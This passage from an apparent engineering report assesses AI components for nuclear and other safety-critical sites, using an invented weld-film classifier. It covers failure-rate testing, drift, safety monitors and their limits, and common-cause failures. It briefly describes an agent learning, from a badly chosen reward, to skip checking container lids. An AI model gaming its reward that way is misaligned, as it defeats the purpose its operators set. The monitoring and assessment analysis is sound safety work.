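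The photograph study includes a mild form of deliberate deception, because a cheat can choose which image generator to use. The four models caught 97.6% of the fakes from the easiest generator and 5.9% of those from the hardest. People caught 93.0% and 48.5%. The 48.5% isn't evidence of skill, because tossing a coin would catch half. But a cheat who knew that only a model was checking could expect to succeed almost every time by using the hardest generator.

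After an error, an investigator can ask an inspector what happened. The answer may be incomplete, or made up afterwards without the inspector realising it, but it often points to something useful, such as glare on the screen. Adelard considers current AI unable to explain its outputs meaningfully, apart from simple types such as decision trees, whose steps people can follow. Language models do give reasons when asked, but in the photograph study, 96% of GPT-5.1's reasons for answering "real" were stock phrases, such as a remark that no AI artefacts were visible, compared with 14% of people's. One person rejected a fake picture of burnt toast served with fresh tomatoes because nobody would plate burnt food that way, while all four models accepted it with high confidence.

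When engineers investigate a classifier's failure, they can repeat the original conditions, which they can't do with a human inspector. They can give the classifier the same film again, cover part of the image or change the contrast, and see when the answer changes. These experiments can show which part of the film mattered, though they may not show why the model treated it as it did.

### Do people and models miss the same cases?

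To find out, researchers give both the same images and record, image by image, who was right. Two observers who are usually right will agree most of the time by chance alone, so researchers correct for this with a measure called error consistency. *LAION-C* (2025), a test set of distorted images for vision models, uses it as follows:

error consistency = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

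Two observers agree on an image when both are right or both are wrong. A value of zero means their errors are unrelated, and a value of one means they fail on exactly the same images.

In the weld example, the inspectors are right on 90% of the 100 defective films and the AI on 95%. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 85.5% of the films and both wrong on 0.5%, for an expected agreement of 86%. If the AI's five misses were all among the inspectors' ten, the observed agreement would be 95% and the error consistency would be (0.95 − 0.86) ÷ (1 − 0.86), or 0.64. Error consistency can't reach one here because the inspectors and the AI make different numbers of errors. If they missed none of the same films, it would be −0.07.

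For people and vision models, *LAION-C* reports values between 0.15 and 0.45. If the weld reader fell in that range, the inspectors would also miss between 1.6 and 3.7 of its five missed defects and catch the rest. In a middle case with two shared misses, the AI finds eight defects that the inspectors would have missed, but three bad welds a year that they would have rejected now go into service. The net gain is still five. The *LAION-C* values come from pictures of ordinary objects, so they may not hold for weld films.

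Xu and colleagues found that people's errors matched other people's errors more closely than almost any model's did. The models whose errors were closest to people's across both moderate and severe distortion had been trained on images paired with text. Vision transformers, a widely used design that often equals or beats others in accuracy, made the least human-like errors under moderate distortion. High accuracy therefore doesn't ensure that a model makes human-like errors. The comparison is limited because only four people judged each condition and none of the tasks required visual expertise.

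Tan and colleagues measured the correlation between errors across 999 pictures. It was 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model, and 0.66 to 0.84 between one model and another. The abstract describes human and model errors as largely uncorrelated, which understates the overlap a little. Only the models were wrong on 18.8% of the pictures, only people on 10.4%, and both on 15.2%. That shared error rate is nearly twice the 8.7% (34.0% × 25.6%) expected if the two groups' errors had been independent. Each picture also had only two or three human answers on average, and the resulting noise lowers the measured correlation between people and models. All four models missed the same 38.8% of the fakes, against the 9.9% expected if they had failed independently. Much of this overlap may come from the pictures themselves, since a few generators produced fakes that were hard for every model.

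The best evidence that people and AI can fail on the same cases comes from skin images. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks of five designs to identify skin conditions and found 823 images that all five got wrong. If the errors had fallen at random, all five would have been wrong on about three images at most. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, then diagnosed 190 of these hard images and 80 that every network had got right. They were correct on 29.6% of the hard images and 66.2% of the easy ones. Poor image quality explains part of this gap, because blurred pictures were more common among the hard images.

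This design compares the two extremes, and most images lie between them, so it doesn't show how much the errors overlap in routine work. Even at the hard extreme, where every network was wrong, the dermatologists were right on about three in ten images. Together with the other studies, this suggests that some of the weld reader's misses would be faint defects on poor films, which inspectors also miss, and others would be defects that an inspector would have caught.

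A site can measure the mixture with the hidden test films suggested earlier if it records the results for each film, not just two totals. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes such a paired audit for hospitals, and its authors know of no reporting standard for clinical AI that requires one. The audit needs a reliable answer for every case. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) covers about 117,000 scans for blood clots in the lung. An AI also read nearly 54,000 of them, and it alone flagged about 1.7% of those. These flags could be catches or false alarms unless someone establishes which of the patients had clots.

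### Is "AI fails unpredictably" too broad?

Narrow classifiers are arguably an exception to the claim that AI fails unpredictably. The weld reader has two possible answers, so its only possible errors are a miss and a false alarm, and it makes the same error every time it gets the same file. Classifier errors can also cluster on particular kinds of case, as they did in the 823 skin images, and developers can look for these clusters.

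Nobody can list all the wrong sentences a language model could write, its answer may vary from one run to the next, and a wrong answer may read as well as a right one. A language model's failures on questions about coffee mugs reveal little about a classifier that reads only radiographs of welds.

Agents, which carry out a series of actions towards a goal, can fail in further ways. If an agent takes 20 steps, gets each one right 97% of the time and never recovers from an error, it completes the task only 54% of the time. Developers often train agents by rewarding good results, and a badly chosen reward can teach the wrong behaviour. A glovebox robot rewarded for moving more containers per hour might learn to skip checking that each lid is closed. Adelard warns that the first steps of an agent's good but unconventional plan may look just like a failure, so a supervisor may stop the agent unnecessarily.

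The objection is therefore largely right, and an assessor should ask how a particular kind of system fails. But a narrow system is easier to analyse only within the conditions it was built for. Tan and colleagues also tested three specialised AI-image detectors, which date from 2020 to 2023, on fakes made by generators from late 2025. The detectors caught 0%, 1.2% and 9.2% of the fakes, while the four general-purpose models averaged 44.1%. The detectors probably did poorly because their training included nothing like these fakes.

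For all three kinds of system, nobody can list in advance the inputs that will cause a failure, but the number of possible kinds of failure differs greatly between them. CNSC, ONR and NRC point to engineering standards that call for the simplest suitable technology, with as few unknown failure types as possible. Under those standards, a site that wants to sort weld films should prefer a classifier to a language model unless the language model offers a large benefit.

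### Causes, pathologies and symptoms

An AI model has no faulty line of code to find, so Adelard regards the idea of a fault inside one as contestable and uses medical terms instead. A cause is a problem with the data, algorithm or software that development and checking failed to remove. A pathology is the resulting unwanted behaviour, such as hallucination or a bias towards one answer. A symptom is something that people or monitoring equipment can observe in the AI's output or on the screen.

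For the weld reader that learned a contractor's stamp, the cause is that one contractor supplied most of the bad welds in the training films. The pathology is a bias towards clearing other contractors' welds. The symptom might be an unusually low rejection rate for those contractors, which a manager could easily take as good news.

Pathologies depend on the type of system. In Adelard's account, a classifier doesn't hallucinate, but it can lean systematically towards a wrong answer because it relies on the wrong features. Some pathologies have no visible symptom, and these need the most attention because a person supervising the AI has nothing to notice. The scheme helps sort problems, but it doesn't estimate how likely any of them is.

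### Looking for the weld reader's failures

Adelard's four phases for finding and managing such problems follow ordinary risk management but cover the system from more points of view.

During scoping, the team decides what counts as part of the system. If the team includes only the model, it will miss most of what can go wrong. For the weld reader, the system should include the X-ray source, the film, the scanner, the image files, the score at which the model flags a film, the radiographers and the people who act on the results. The team also looks up known problems with similar systems.

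The team then models the system in several ways. One diagram could show a film's path from the weld to the archive, and another what the radiographer does minute by minute. A supply-chain model would record who trained the original AI model and on what data. A chart of responsibilities would show who may change the flagging score.

To identify hazards, the team challenges each part of the models with prompts called guidewords, such as "more", "less" and "other", a technique engineers also use to examine chemical plants. "Less" applied to the image might suggest a faded film, and "other" might suggest a film from a different weld. The team should also check for hazards in ordinary equipment. *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) analyses how control of a reactor could pass between a person and an AI. For the AI, it lists gaps in the training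 data, sensor failures, power loss, overheating and radiation damage, all of which could affect the controller of a glovebox robot. For the person, it lists too much or too little trust, poor training and distraction.

For the weld reader, this phase might produce the following list:

| Failure | Likely cause | How it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Misses fine cracks | Too few examples in training | Not in the output; hidden test films with fine cracks would reveal it |
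| Clears bad welds from some contractors | The model learned a stamp | The answer changes when an engineer covers the stamp |
| Misses defects on films from a new scanner | All the training films came from the old one | The share of flagged films shifts when the scanner changes |
| Gives opposite answers on two exposures of one weld | An abrupt boundary between similar images | Repeat exposures disagree |
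| Clears an unreadable film | The model can answer only "cleared" or "defective" | Not in the output; a separate check on image quality would catch it |
| Clears a bad weld with a score of 0.99, and nobody samples it | Engineers treated the score as a probability | Defects turn up once radiographers sample high-scoring films |
| Flags hundreds of sound welds | Engineers set the flagging score too low | The radiographers' queue grows within days |
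| Clears an image that someone has altered | Weak control over the files | The file no longer matches the scanner's original |
| Files a result under the wrong weld | An ordinary software fault | The repair crew finds a sound weld where the record says there is a crack |

Only the flood of false alarms would be obvious to everyone, and re-reading a sample of cleared films finds misses slowly. If a radiographer re-reads one cleared film in 20, one of the AI's five yearly misses will appear in the sample about once every four years. A radiographer who overlooks 10% of defects would find one about every four and a half years. This assumes the AI's misses are no harder than average for a person to spot, and the skin images suggest that some would be much harder. Hidden test films with known defects would reveal a problem far sooner.

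In the last phase, the team decides which risks it can accept and when to repeat the analysis. Adelard suggests basing the timing on how uncertain and complex the application is and how much harm an error could do. For the weld reader, sensible triggers would include a new scanner, a new type of weld, a retrained model, and a report of an unfamiliar failure at another site.

Analysts of human error can start from Reason's categories and HEART's 38 conditions, which rest on decades of experience. Adelard expects more AI pathologies to emerge as use spreads, and recommends research to build a comparable catalogue with matching guidewords. Until that catalogue exists, a site can only roughly estimate how much its own list leaves out, by recording whether the team had foreseen each failure that testers find. If testers find 30 failures and ten of them were not on the list, the team should expect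 more unforeseen failures in service and return to the modelling phase.

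## How often an AI component fails, and what testing can show

A site that wants to rely on the weld reader's 5% miss rate has to measure it. In 2024 CNSC, ONR and NRC said that no method for measuring such a rate existed, which made it hard to rely on an AI component at any integrity level, meaning how dependably a safety function must work. That dependability might have to come from the design of the system around the AI.

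Researchers have since proposed several methods that give a usable failure rate for a narrow, frozen model, as long as the claimed rate isn't too low and the conditions of use stay the same. For the very low rates that reactor control requires, the regulators' statement still holds in practice.

### What a failure rate means for a frozen model

A frozen classifier gives the same answer to the same film every time, so it seems odd to speak of its chance of failing. The chance comes from the films, because nobody knows which weld will arrive next. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, uses this idea to define the failure probability of a model:

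failure probability = the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs that the model gets wrong

Suppose the weld reader misses every fine crack on a faded film and nothing else. If faded films with fine cracks rise from 5% to 15% of the films that show defects, its miss rate also rises from 5% to 15%, even though the model has not changed.

Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, used the definition to work out how good a model has to be. A camera on a taxiing aircraft looks for No Entry signs, and the system warns the pilots when they approach one. The aircraft's safety targets allow the sign detector to fail in at most two of 10,000 taxi operations. The system has time to examine 12 images and confirms a sign if the model finds it in at least six, so it fails only if the model misses the sign in seven or more. If each miss is an independent event with a probability of 0.1, this happens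 about five times in 100,000. The target would still be met at 0.124, so Pai's requirement of 0.1 for each image leaves a margin, though it is much looser than the target for the whole system.

The weak point is the assumption that the images are independent. Successive images from one camera are almost the same, and a model that misses a sign because of glare in one will probably miss it in the next. If all 12 answers always agreed, the system would miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target. Pai accepts that the images are not independent, but says the assumption serves only to set the requirement and that engineers must then verify the finished system on real sequences of images. A test that shows a miss rate of 0.1 on single images therefore doesn't show that the system meets its target.

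Salako and Muhammad (2026) start from operating records instead in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. Their example is a classifier in an automated car that either allows a planned movement or intervenes. They estimate its probability of failure per classification for one software version in one narrow set of conditions, such as city junctions with traffic lights, in dry daylight, at 10 to 15 metres per second.

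Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor state only what the evidence supports about an unknown failure rate, for example 90% confidence that the classifier meets its design target. Ordinary Bayesian statistics starts with a complete probability distribution for that rate and updates it as data arrive, but nobody can justify every detail of such a distribution. The conservative calculation uses whichever distribution fits the assessor's statement and leaves the least confidence after the data. Earlier evidence still counts, though for a new AI there may be little of it.

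Salako and Muhammad found that records which show only that a classifier failed, and not how, can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when assessors try to use them cautiously. In an extreme case at the weld site, a model that clears every film would be right on 9,900 films out of 10,000. Its record would show 99% accuracy, although it missed all 100 defects.

Good records also take a lot of work. If the classifier makes the car brake, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, and analysts have to work out from the logged data whether braking was necessary. The glovebox would present the same problem each time a safety device stopped the arm.

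A language model is harder to assess in this way, because the assessor would need to know how often users ask each kind of question. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's questions were of the easier kind and 10% of the harder kind, the model would succeed 87% of the time for that user, compared with 59% for a user with the opposite mix.

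### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose an AI reads *n* films with known defects and finds every defect. The assessor wants to claim that its true miss rate is below some value *p*. If the true rate were exactly *p*, the chance of getting through all *n* films without a miss would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To make the claim with 95% confidence, the assessor needs that chance to be 5% or less:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3 ÷ *p*

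The shortcut works because ln 0.05 is very close to −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Tests needed without a single failure | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| Misses fewer than 5% of defects | 59 defects | Seven months at the weld site |
| Misses fewer than 1% of defects | 299 defects | Three years at the weld site |
| Misses fewer than 1 defect in 10,000 | About 30,000 defects | 300 years at the weld site |
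| Fails less than once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | 342,000 years for one machine |

The weld site reads 10,000 films a year, but only the 100 with a defect test the model's ability to find one. Aviation authorities expect faults that could bring down an airliner to occur no more than once in a billion hours. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, puts the failure rates required for nuclear process control at around one in a million, which would take 3 million failure-free tests to demonstrate. Testing on that scale is impractical for most safety systems, with or without AI. Engineers achieve such rates in conventional equipment by combining components whose failure rates they can measure and whose ways of failing they know.

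The AI's true miss rate also has to be well below the claimed rate for it to have a good chance of passing. A model with a true miss rate of 5% has only about a 5% chance of catching all 59 defects, and a model with a true miss rate of 1% has a 55% chance. The assessor can allow some misses, but the test then has to be longer. With one miss allowed, the 1% claim takes 473 defects, nearly five years' worth at the weld site. The invented weld reader misses one defect in 20, so no honest test of any length would support a 1% claim for it.

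Testing whether the AI misses fewer defects than the inspectors takes less data. Suppose the AI reads one year's 100 defects and misses five. The assessor can't quite rule out a true miss rate of 10%, the same as the inspectors', because a model with that rate would miss five or fewer 5.8% of the time. If the AI misses ten out of 200, the corresponding chance is below 1%. So two years of defects, or 200 films collected in advance, would be enough to distinguish the AI from a workforce known to miss exactly 10%. The test has to be larger than that because the inspectors' rate is itself an estimate.

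*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) makes a similar point about object-detection components in automated cars. Estimating a reliable component's failure rate accurately takes a lot of data, which is usually scarce, so the uncertainty of the estimate has to be quantified too. At the weld site, a report of "5% missed" should therefore read "five missed out of 100, so probably between 2% and 11%".

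False alarms are much easier to measure, since the site reads 9,900 sound films a year. If the AI flagged none of them, the assessor could claim a false alarm rate below 0.03% after one year.

All these sample sizes assume that the tests are separate events. Ten X-rays of the same weld count for little more than one.

### The tested mix

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows how the mix of test cases changes measured accuracy. In its example, an AI recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94% accuracy. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Both results are correct for their test sets, but a customer in Germany, where there are about four cats to every three dogs, will see 90.7%.

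The mix of weld defects can decide whether the AI or the inspectors perform better. Suppose the AI misses 2% of gas bubbles and 32% of fine cracks, and a year's 100 defects consist of 90 bubbles and ten cracks. On average, it misses 1.8 bubbles and 3.2 cracks, or five defects. If a new welding process changes the mix to 70 bubbles and 30 cracks, the same model misses an average of 1.4 bubbles and 9.6 cracks, or 11 defects, one more than the inspectors missed under the old mix. The inspectors might also do worse on the new mix, so the site would have to test both again.

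Wiesbrock, who works for a Berlin software company, proposes a way to match the mix of test cases to the conditions the system will meet in operation. Engineers first write a structured description of those conditions. For a driverless train, this covers the curves of the track, the signals, the weather and the vehicles at crossings. They estimate how common each feature is and how the features depend on one another, since fog and summer heat rarely go together. A computer then draws test cases at random in those proportions, and the engineers use standard statistics to tell when they have run enough. Ideally, they keep dividing the categories until the AI component fails equally often throughout each one. Wiesbrock concedes that this is hardly possible with realistic resources, but reports that in earlier experiments even a rough model of the mix gave much better estimates than testing equal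 numbers of every combination.

A purely random sample contains few rare defects, so the site can test rare defects in larger numbers and correct for the oversampling afterwards. If it tests the AI on 300 bubbles and 300 cracks, the AI misses about six bubbles and 96 cracks, a raw miss rate of 17%. Weighting the two rates by the real mix gives 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%. The site then has the overall miss rate and a good estimate for cracks, and when the mix changes it can recalculate the overall rate without running a new test.

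Such a correction works only for differences that the engineers recorded. If the AI does badly on films from one contractor and nobody recorded which films came from that contractor, the weights can't correct for it.

### Updates and drift

A test result also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. When engineers change ordinary software, they work out which parts the change could affect and retest those parts. Adelard notes that this doesn't work for a trained model, because even reordering the training data can significantly change the resulting model. Any change to the data, the model's design or the training process is therefore likely to require complete retesting.

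If the weld site spends three years collecting 299 defects without a miss and then retrains the model, the evidence for the 1% claim applies to a model it no longer uses. The site could keep the 299 films and run the new version on them in an afternoon, but only if the developers never use them to train the model or to choose between versions. Suppose they train 20 versions, each with a true miss rate of 5%, and try all of them on the 59-defect test. If the versions' misses are unrelated, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes without a miss, and that version would look better than it is.

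Drift can also undermine a test result, and CNSC, ONR and NRC distinguish two forms. In data drift, the original data no longer represent what the model receives in operation, for example because the X-ray source has aged and the films have become paler. In model drift, the relationship the model learned no longer holds. For example, if the site switched to a new alloy in which a harmless-looking shadow marks a serious flaw, the films might look much the same, but the right answers would have changed.

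Adelard describes a trade-off in preparing for drift. A model trained on a broad set of data may be somewhat less accurate at first than one trained on data that closely match present conditions, but it may hold up better when conditions change. The better choice depends on how soon the site expects to replace its equipment and how quickly it would notice a decline in performance.

A site might not notice quickly if the miss rate of an AI that inspects weld films rose from 5% to 10%. Suppose the site adds 20 films with known defects to the workload each month. The AI would miss one a month on average at the lower rate and two at the higher rate, a difference easily lost in ordinary variation. Over a year, the expected misses are 12 and 24, which are much easier to tell apart. By then, with 100 real defects a year, the AI would have let through about five more bad welds than the site expected.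 Checks on the films, such as their average brightness, can reveal a change in the equipment within days, but not whether the AI still detects defects as reliably after the change.

### Synthetic defects and confidence scores

If the site sees ten fine cracks a year, it would take 30 years to collect the 299 needed to support a 1% failure-rate claim for cracks. Engineers could instead produce thousands of examples in a day by simulating X-rays of cracked welds or adding drawn cracks to films of sound welds.

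Synthetic images help with training and can expose weaknesses, but they are weak evidence for a failure rate. Adelard objects that every simulation simplifies something, and that engineers have little understanding of how even small differences in the data affect a model. A drawn crack might have a slightly sharper edge than a real one, and the AI might learn to detect that edge. If it then found all 299 synthetic cracks, the assessor could claim a miss rate below 1% on synthetic cracks but would know little about the miss rate on real ones. Adelard thinks simulated data can help fill gaps left by other sources, but expects it to be hard to build confidence in a model trained only on simulated data.

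The site could instead weld test pieces badly on purpose and X-ray them on its own equipment. This costs more per film, and a deliberate crack may still differ from an accidental one, but the film, scanner and metal are all real. The assessor should report results for accidental, deliberate and synthetic defects separately. If the miss rates differ widely, a combined rate would hide that difference, which is the most useful finding.

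The model's own confidence scores can't replace these tests. Adelard notes that a model may learn the scores in training, derive them from the strength of its output signal or base them on its answers to similar inputs, and that none of these methods measures how often the model is wrong.

Even a score that engineers have checked against real results can go out of date. Ignoring false alarms, the weld reader clears about 9,900 films a year, five of which show a defect, so roughly one cleared film in 2,000 is bad. If a faulty welding machine then triples the number of defective welds and the AI still misses 5% of them, it clears 15 bad welds a year, or about one cleared film in 650. The probability of a defect depends on how common defects currently are. The AI calculates each score from one film alone, which doesn't show how common they are, so the scores of those 15 films need not reflect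 the increase.

### Limiting what a wrong answer can do

Testing can't establish very low failure rates, so the practical approach is to make a high rate tolerable. Engineers do this by putting a simple conventional safeguard between the AI and the hazard, and basing most of the safety claim on that safeguard.

In the glovebox, the safeguard could be a switch that cuts power to the arm when it presses on anything too hard. Suppose the AI orders an unsafe movement ten times a year, and the switch fails to act once in 1,000 demands. The expected frequency of the hazard is

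10 × 0.001 = 0.01 times a year, or once in 100 years

Both numbers can be measured. The site can log every time the switch acts, and at ten demands a year it will soon have a fair estimate of how often the AI misbehaves. About 3,000 failure-free trials would support the figure for the switch, and engineers already know how switches fail. If the AI misbehaved ten times as often as expected, the hazard would occur once in ten years, but the site would see the higher rate in its log long before the hazard was likely to occur.

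Multiplying the AI's rate of unsafe movements by the switch's failure rate is valid only if the switch fails independently of the AI. Suppose both rely on the same force sensor, and a failure of that sensor causes one in every 100 of the AI's unsafe movements. The switch can't work in those cases. With 10 unsafe movements a year, they contribute 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 hazards a year, and the other 9.9 movements contribute about 0.01. The total is 0.11, eleven times the original estimate, so the switch needs its own sensor. A shared cause can also affect many sites at once if the sites use the same AI.

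A stronger version of the idea is to make every possible output safe, so that nobody has to detect a wrong one. A valve might have a physical stop that prevents it from opening beyond a safe flow, or the arm might be too short to reach the wall. For this to work, every combination of permitted outputs must be safe, and Adelard thinks that is feasible only for simple outputs or physically constrained systems. Even then, a random number generator behind the same stops would be just as safe, so the operator still has to show that the AI does the job better than conventional equipment.

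Bye applies the same reasoning to a machine-learning controller that regulates the level in a tank. If its inputs and outputs are limited, engineers can test it for its intended use, and existing back-up systems can handle the consequences when it fails. Bye does not extend this reasoning to language models, because they can hallucinate.

For some tasks, simple software can check an answer that it couldn't have produced. If the AI proposes a sequence of movements for the robot, conventional software can first run it in a simulated glovebox and reject any plan that hits the wall. The AI can then propose ten bad plans for every good one without creating danger, provided that the simulation matches the real glovebox.

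This approach works poorly for the weld reader. It has only two possible answers, both legitimate, and no simple device can tell whether "cleared" is right for a particular film. The best available safeguard is the pressure test, which misses one bad weld in ten. If the test catches the AI's misses as readily as the inspectors', then on average 0.5 of the AI's five misses a year would get past it, compared with one of the inspectors' ten. That 0.5 a year is 50 times the frequency of the hazard in the glovebox calculation, so the safety case for welds depends much more on the measured miss rate.

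### Three kinds of monitor

Monitors fall between a plain switch and no safeguard. They watch the AI while it works and intervene when something looks wrong. Adelard divides them into environment, health and behaviour monitors.

**Environment monitors** check that the AI is receiving the kind of input its developers built it for. At the weld site, a program could reject films that are too dark, too pale or from an unknown scanner. Limits are easy to set for temperature or pressure but much harder for images, because requirements such as "adequate lighting" can't be written as a simple rule. A model could learn to recognise unfamiliar images, but it would have many of the same problems as the AI it monitors because it would also learn from the training data. Adelard advises against relying heavily on such detection at present. Sometimes the site can control the environment instead, for example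 by installing lamps in the glovebox to prevent shadows.

Shorthill, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control*, tested a monitor at Idaho National Laboratory that rejects an AI's estimate when the case is too far from the nearest training examples. The AI estimated the temperature at the centre of a reactor's fuel from the coolant flow and one other temperature, and an estimate counted as correct if it was within 10°C. On 255 simulated coolant failures similar to those in training, the monitor rejected every wrong estimate, but also 10.8% of the correct ones.

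On 255 failures hotter than those in training, the monitor again accepted no wrong estimate and rejected most of the correct ones. Shorthill and colleagues report that it rejected 68.4% of the correct estimates, although their count for the same AI without the monitor implies about 60%. When a temperature sensor slowly drifted, the monitor rejected every estimate that the drift had pushed outside the 10°C limit.

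The monitor's perfect record on wrong estimates is weaker evidence than the 510,000 estimates in each set suggest, because they came from only 255 simulated failures with 2,000 moments in each, and neighbouring moments are nearly identical. If each simulated failure counts as one test, a perfect record on 255 supports only the claim that the monitor lets a wrong estimate through in fewer than about 1.2% of such failures. The record also depended on the monitor's settings. When the researchers tuned it to reject as few correct estimates as possible on the training data, it let some wrong ones through on new data. The AI had just two inputs, whereas an X-ray image has many thousands, and finding "nearby" training examples is far harder among images. Shorthill and colleagues also tried to derive a reliability figure from the monitor's measure, but describe the result as only a preliminary estimate.

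**Health monitors** look inside the AI for signs of uncertainty or strain. Most depend on the confidence scores already described or on another quantity the AI produces, so the fault that causes a wrong answer can also make the monitor show no problem. They may be useful for choosing which films a radiographer reads first, but an assessor should give them little credit in a failure calculation unless tests show that they catch a known share of the errors.

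**Behaviour monitors** check the AI's outputs against limits that engineers know to be safe. The force switch in the glovebox is one example, and a speed limit or a zone that the arm may not enter would be others. These monitors are the easiest to justify because conventional equipment can do the checking and the limits don't depend on understanding the AI. But an output can be within the limits and still be wrong. For example, an arm that gently places a container in the wrong rack doesn't trip the force switch. Tighter limits catch more errors, but they also restrict more of the freedom that makes the AI useful. For systems that plan long sequences of actions, Adelard expects that monitors can often react only once the plant has reached an unsafe state, because nobody can tell beforehand whether the sequence is correct.

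A monitor also needs a safe action to take when it steps in. For the robot arm, stopping is usually safe, unless the arm is holding an open container. For the weld reader, the monitor can send the film to a radiographer. If it rejected correct answers as often as the Idaho monitor did on familiar cases, radiographers would have to read more than 1,000 extra films a year, which the site has to count as part of the cost of using the AI. Elsewhere the fallback is usually a person too, since a conventional system that could take over the task would probably be doing it already.

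## When every copy fails at once

Suppose that 20 sites like the one in the weld example all buy the same AI. Together they have 2,000 defective welds a year. Inspectors who miss 10% would let through about 200, and chance alone would move that total by no more than 13 in two years out of three. The AI normally misses 5%, or 100. But every site runs the same model and receives the same updates, and in one year out of 20 a faulty update raises the miss rate to 50% for the whole year, so the AI misses 1,000 defects.

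An AI system that misses 100 defects in 95% of years and 1,000 in the other 5% has a long-run average of 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 145 missed defects a year, fewer than the 200 that human inspectors miss. In a bad year, however, it misses five times as many as they do. A five-year trial would probably not reveal this, because there is a 77% chance that it would not include a bad year.

If the harm is proportional to the number of missed defects, the average miss rate is the right measure and the sites should use the AI. Over 20 years it would miss about 2,900 defects, compared with 4,000 for the inspectors. But safety systems often rely on two things not going wrong together. Suppose a plant has two parallel pipes, either of which can do the job, and each has a defective weld. The chance that inspectors miss both defects is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. For the AI it is 0.25% in a normal year and 25%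 in a bad one, which averages about 1.5%. The AI misses fewer defects overall than the inspectors but is more likely to miss both defects in a plant like this.

The figure of 13 is right only if inspectors make their errors independently, which they don't quite do. If all 20 sites send their staff on the same course, and the instructor teaches that a certain shadow is harmless, everyone who believes this will clear the flaw that causes the shadow. A shared procedure that allows too little time for each film would also raise the miss rate everywhere. If the rate rose to 15%, the inspectors would miss 300 defects.

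Even so, people who share a difficulty don't respond to it identically. Cino and colleagues found that six dermatologists also did badly on the skin images that every network got wrong, but their agreement with one another fell from 0.46 on the easy images to 0.28 on these hard ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

### The beta-factor model

Engineers had this problem with ordinary equipment long before AI. Two pumps can fail together because they came from the same bad batch, or because one technician serviced both wrongly. The simplest way to allow for such common-cause failures is the beta-factor model, in which β is the share of a component's failures that hit every copy at once. If one component fails with probability *Q*, then

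chance that both copies fail = β*Q* + ((1 − β)*Q*)²

Two pumps can fail together because of a shared cause or because two separate failures happen to coincide. If each pump fails once in 100 demands and the failures are unrelated, both fail once in 10,000. If one in ten of each pump's failures has a shared cause, both fail about 11 times in 10,000, nearly all of them from shared causes.

Suppose a weld site runs a second copy of its AI and sends a film to a radiographer if either copy flags it. Because the copies always agree, β is 1 and the formula reduces to *Q*. The pair therefore misses the same five defects as one copy, and the second copy helps only if the computer running the first one crashes.

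A single β lumps all shared causes together. For digital control systems, Shorthill and colleagues instead group components by what they share, such as an input, a functional requirement or a design, and give each group its own failure probability. This suits AI well. Two models from different suppliers may share only the site's scanner, but both may fail if it produces pale images. For AI, the shared features should also include training films, expert labels and any public model that both suppliers started from.

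### How much a different model helps

Analysts estimate β for pumps from long records of failures. A site can measure the overlap between two AI models' errors directly by giving both models the same films and counting the defects that both miss.

Nagao and Machida (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, using programs that find objects in images from a driving simulator, a task similar to finding defects in X-rays. An error meant missing an object or reporting one that wasn't there. One detector made errors on 19.4% of objects. That detector and a later model from the same family were both wrong on 14.5%. In the best pair, which combined two different designs, both were wrong on 7.1%.

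From their published figures, β works out at about 0.75 for the related pair and 0.25 for the unrelated one. Applying those values to a weld reader that misses 5% gives a rough idea of what a second model is worth:

| Second reader | β | Defects both miss, per 100 | Defects both miss, 20 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 0 | 0.25 | 5 |
| Different design | 0.25 | 1.4 | 28 |
| Same family | 0.75 | 3.8 | 75 |
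| Identical copy | 1 | 5 | 100 |

The simulator detectors were much less accurate than the weld reader, so the middle rows are only illustrative. Using different detectors also produces disagreements. At least one of the five was right on 95.6% of objects, but all five were right on only 62.8%, so a person or a voting rule would have to settle the roughly one third that only some got right. Changing only the input helped less. One detector fed by five cameras was wrong from every view on 9.7% of objects, while five different detectors on one camera were all wrong on 4.4%.

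Different suppliers may also sell models that are closer relatives than they appear. Developers often take a large public image model, freeze it and train only a small final part on their own images. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Different Models, Shared Failures*, built such systems from 11 public models and had them outline organs and growths in medical images. They counted a case as a failure if its score fell in the lowest third. They then converted the average correlation between failures, ρ, into the number of independent models that a group of *M* is worth:

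effective number = *M* ÷ (1 + (*M* − 1) × ρ)

Groups of four different public models were equivalent to between 1.56 and 2.92 independent ones, depending on the task. In a larger set of 17 systems, scores on individual cases correlated at 0.96 or more between systems that shared a frozen model, at 0.40 to 0.75 between systems whose models came from one family, and at 0.19 to 0.65 otherwise. Retraining the public models on the medical images did not consistently make the groups more diverse. A site that wants a second opinion should therefore ask each supplier which public model it started from.

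Some errors come from the images, and changing the model doesn't remove them. In *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026), ten classifiers of different designs labelled the pixels of images taken at many wavelengths. All ten got the same 1,779 pixels wrong, and almost all of these belonged to two classes that the models confused because of their spectra. Similarly, every weld reader would miss a crack that leaves no mark on the X-ray, but an ultrasonic test, which detects flaws by their echoes, might find it.

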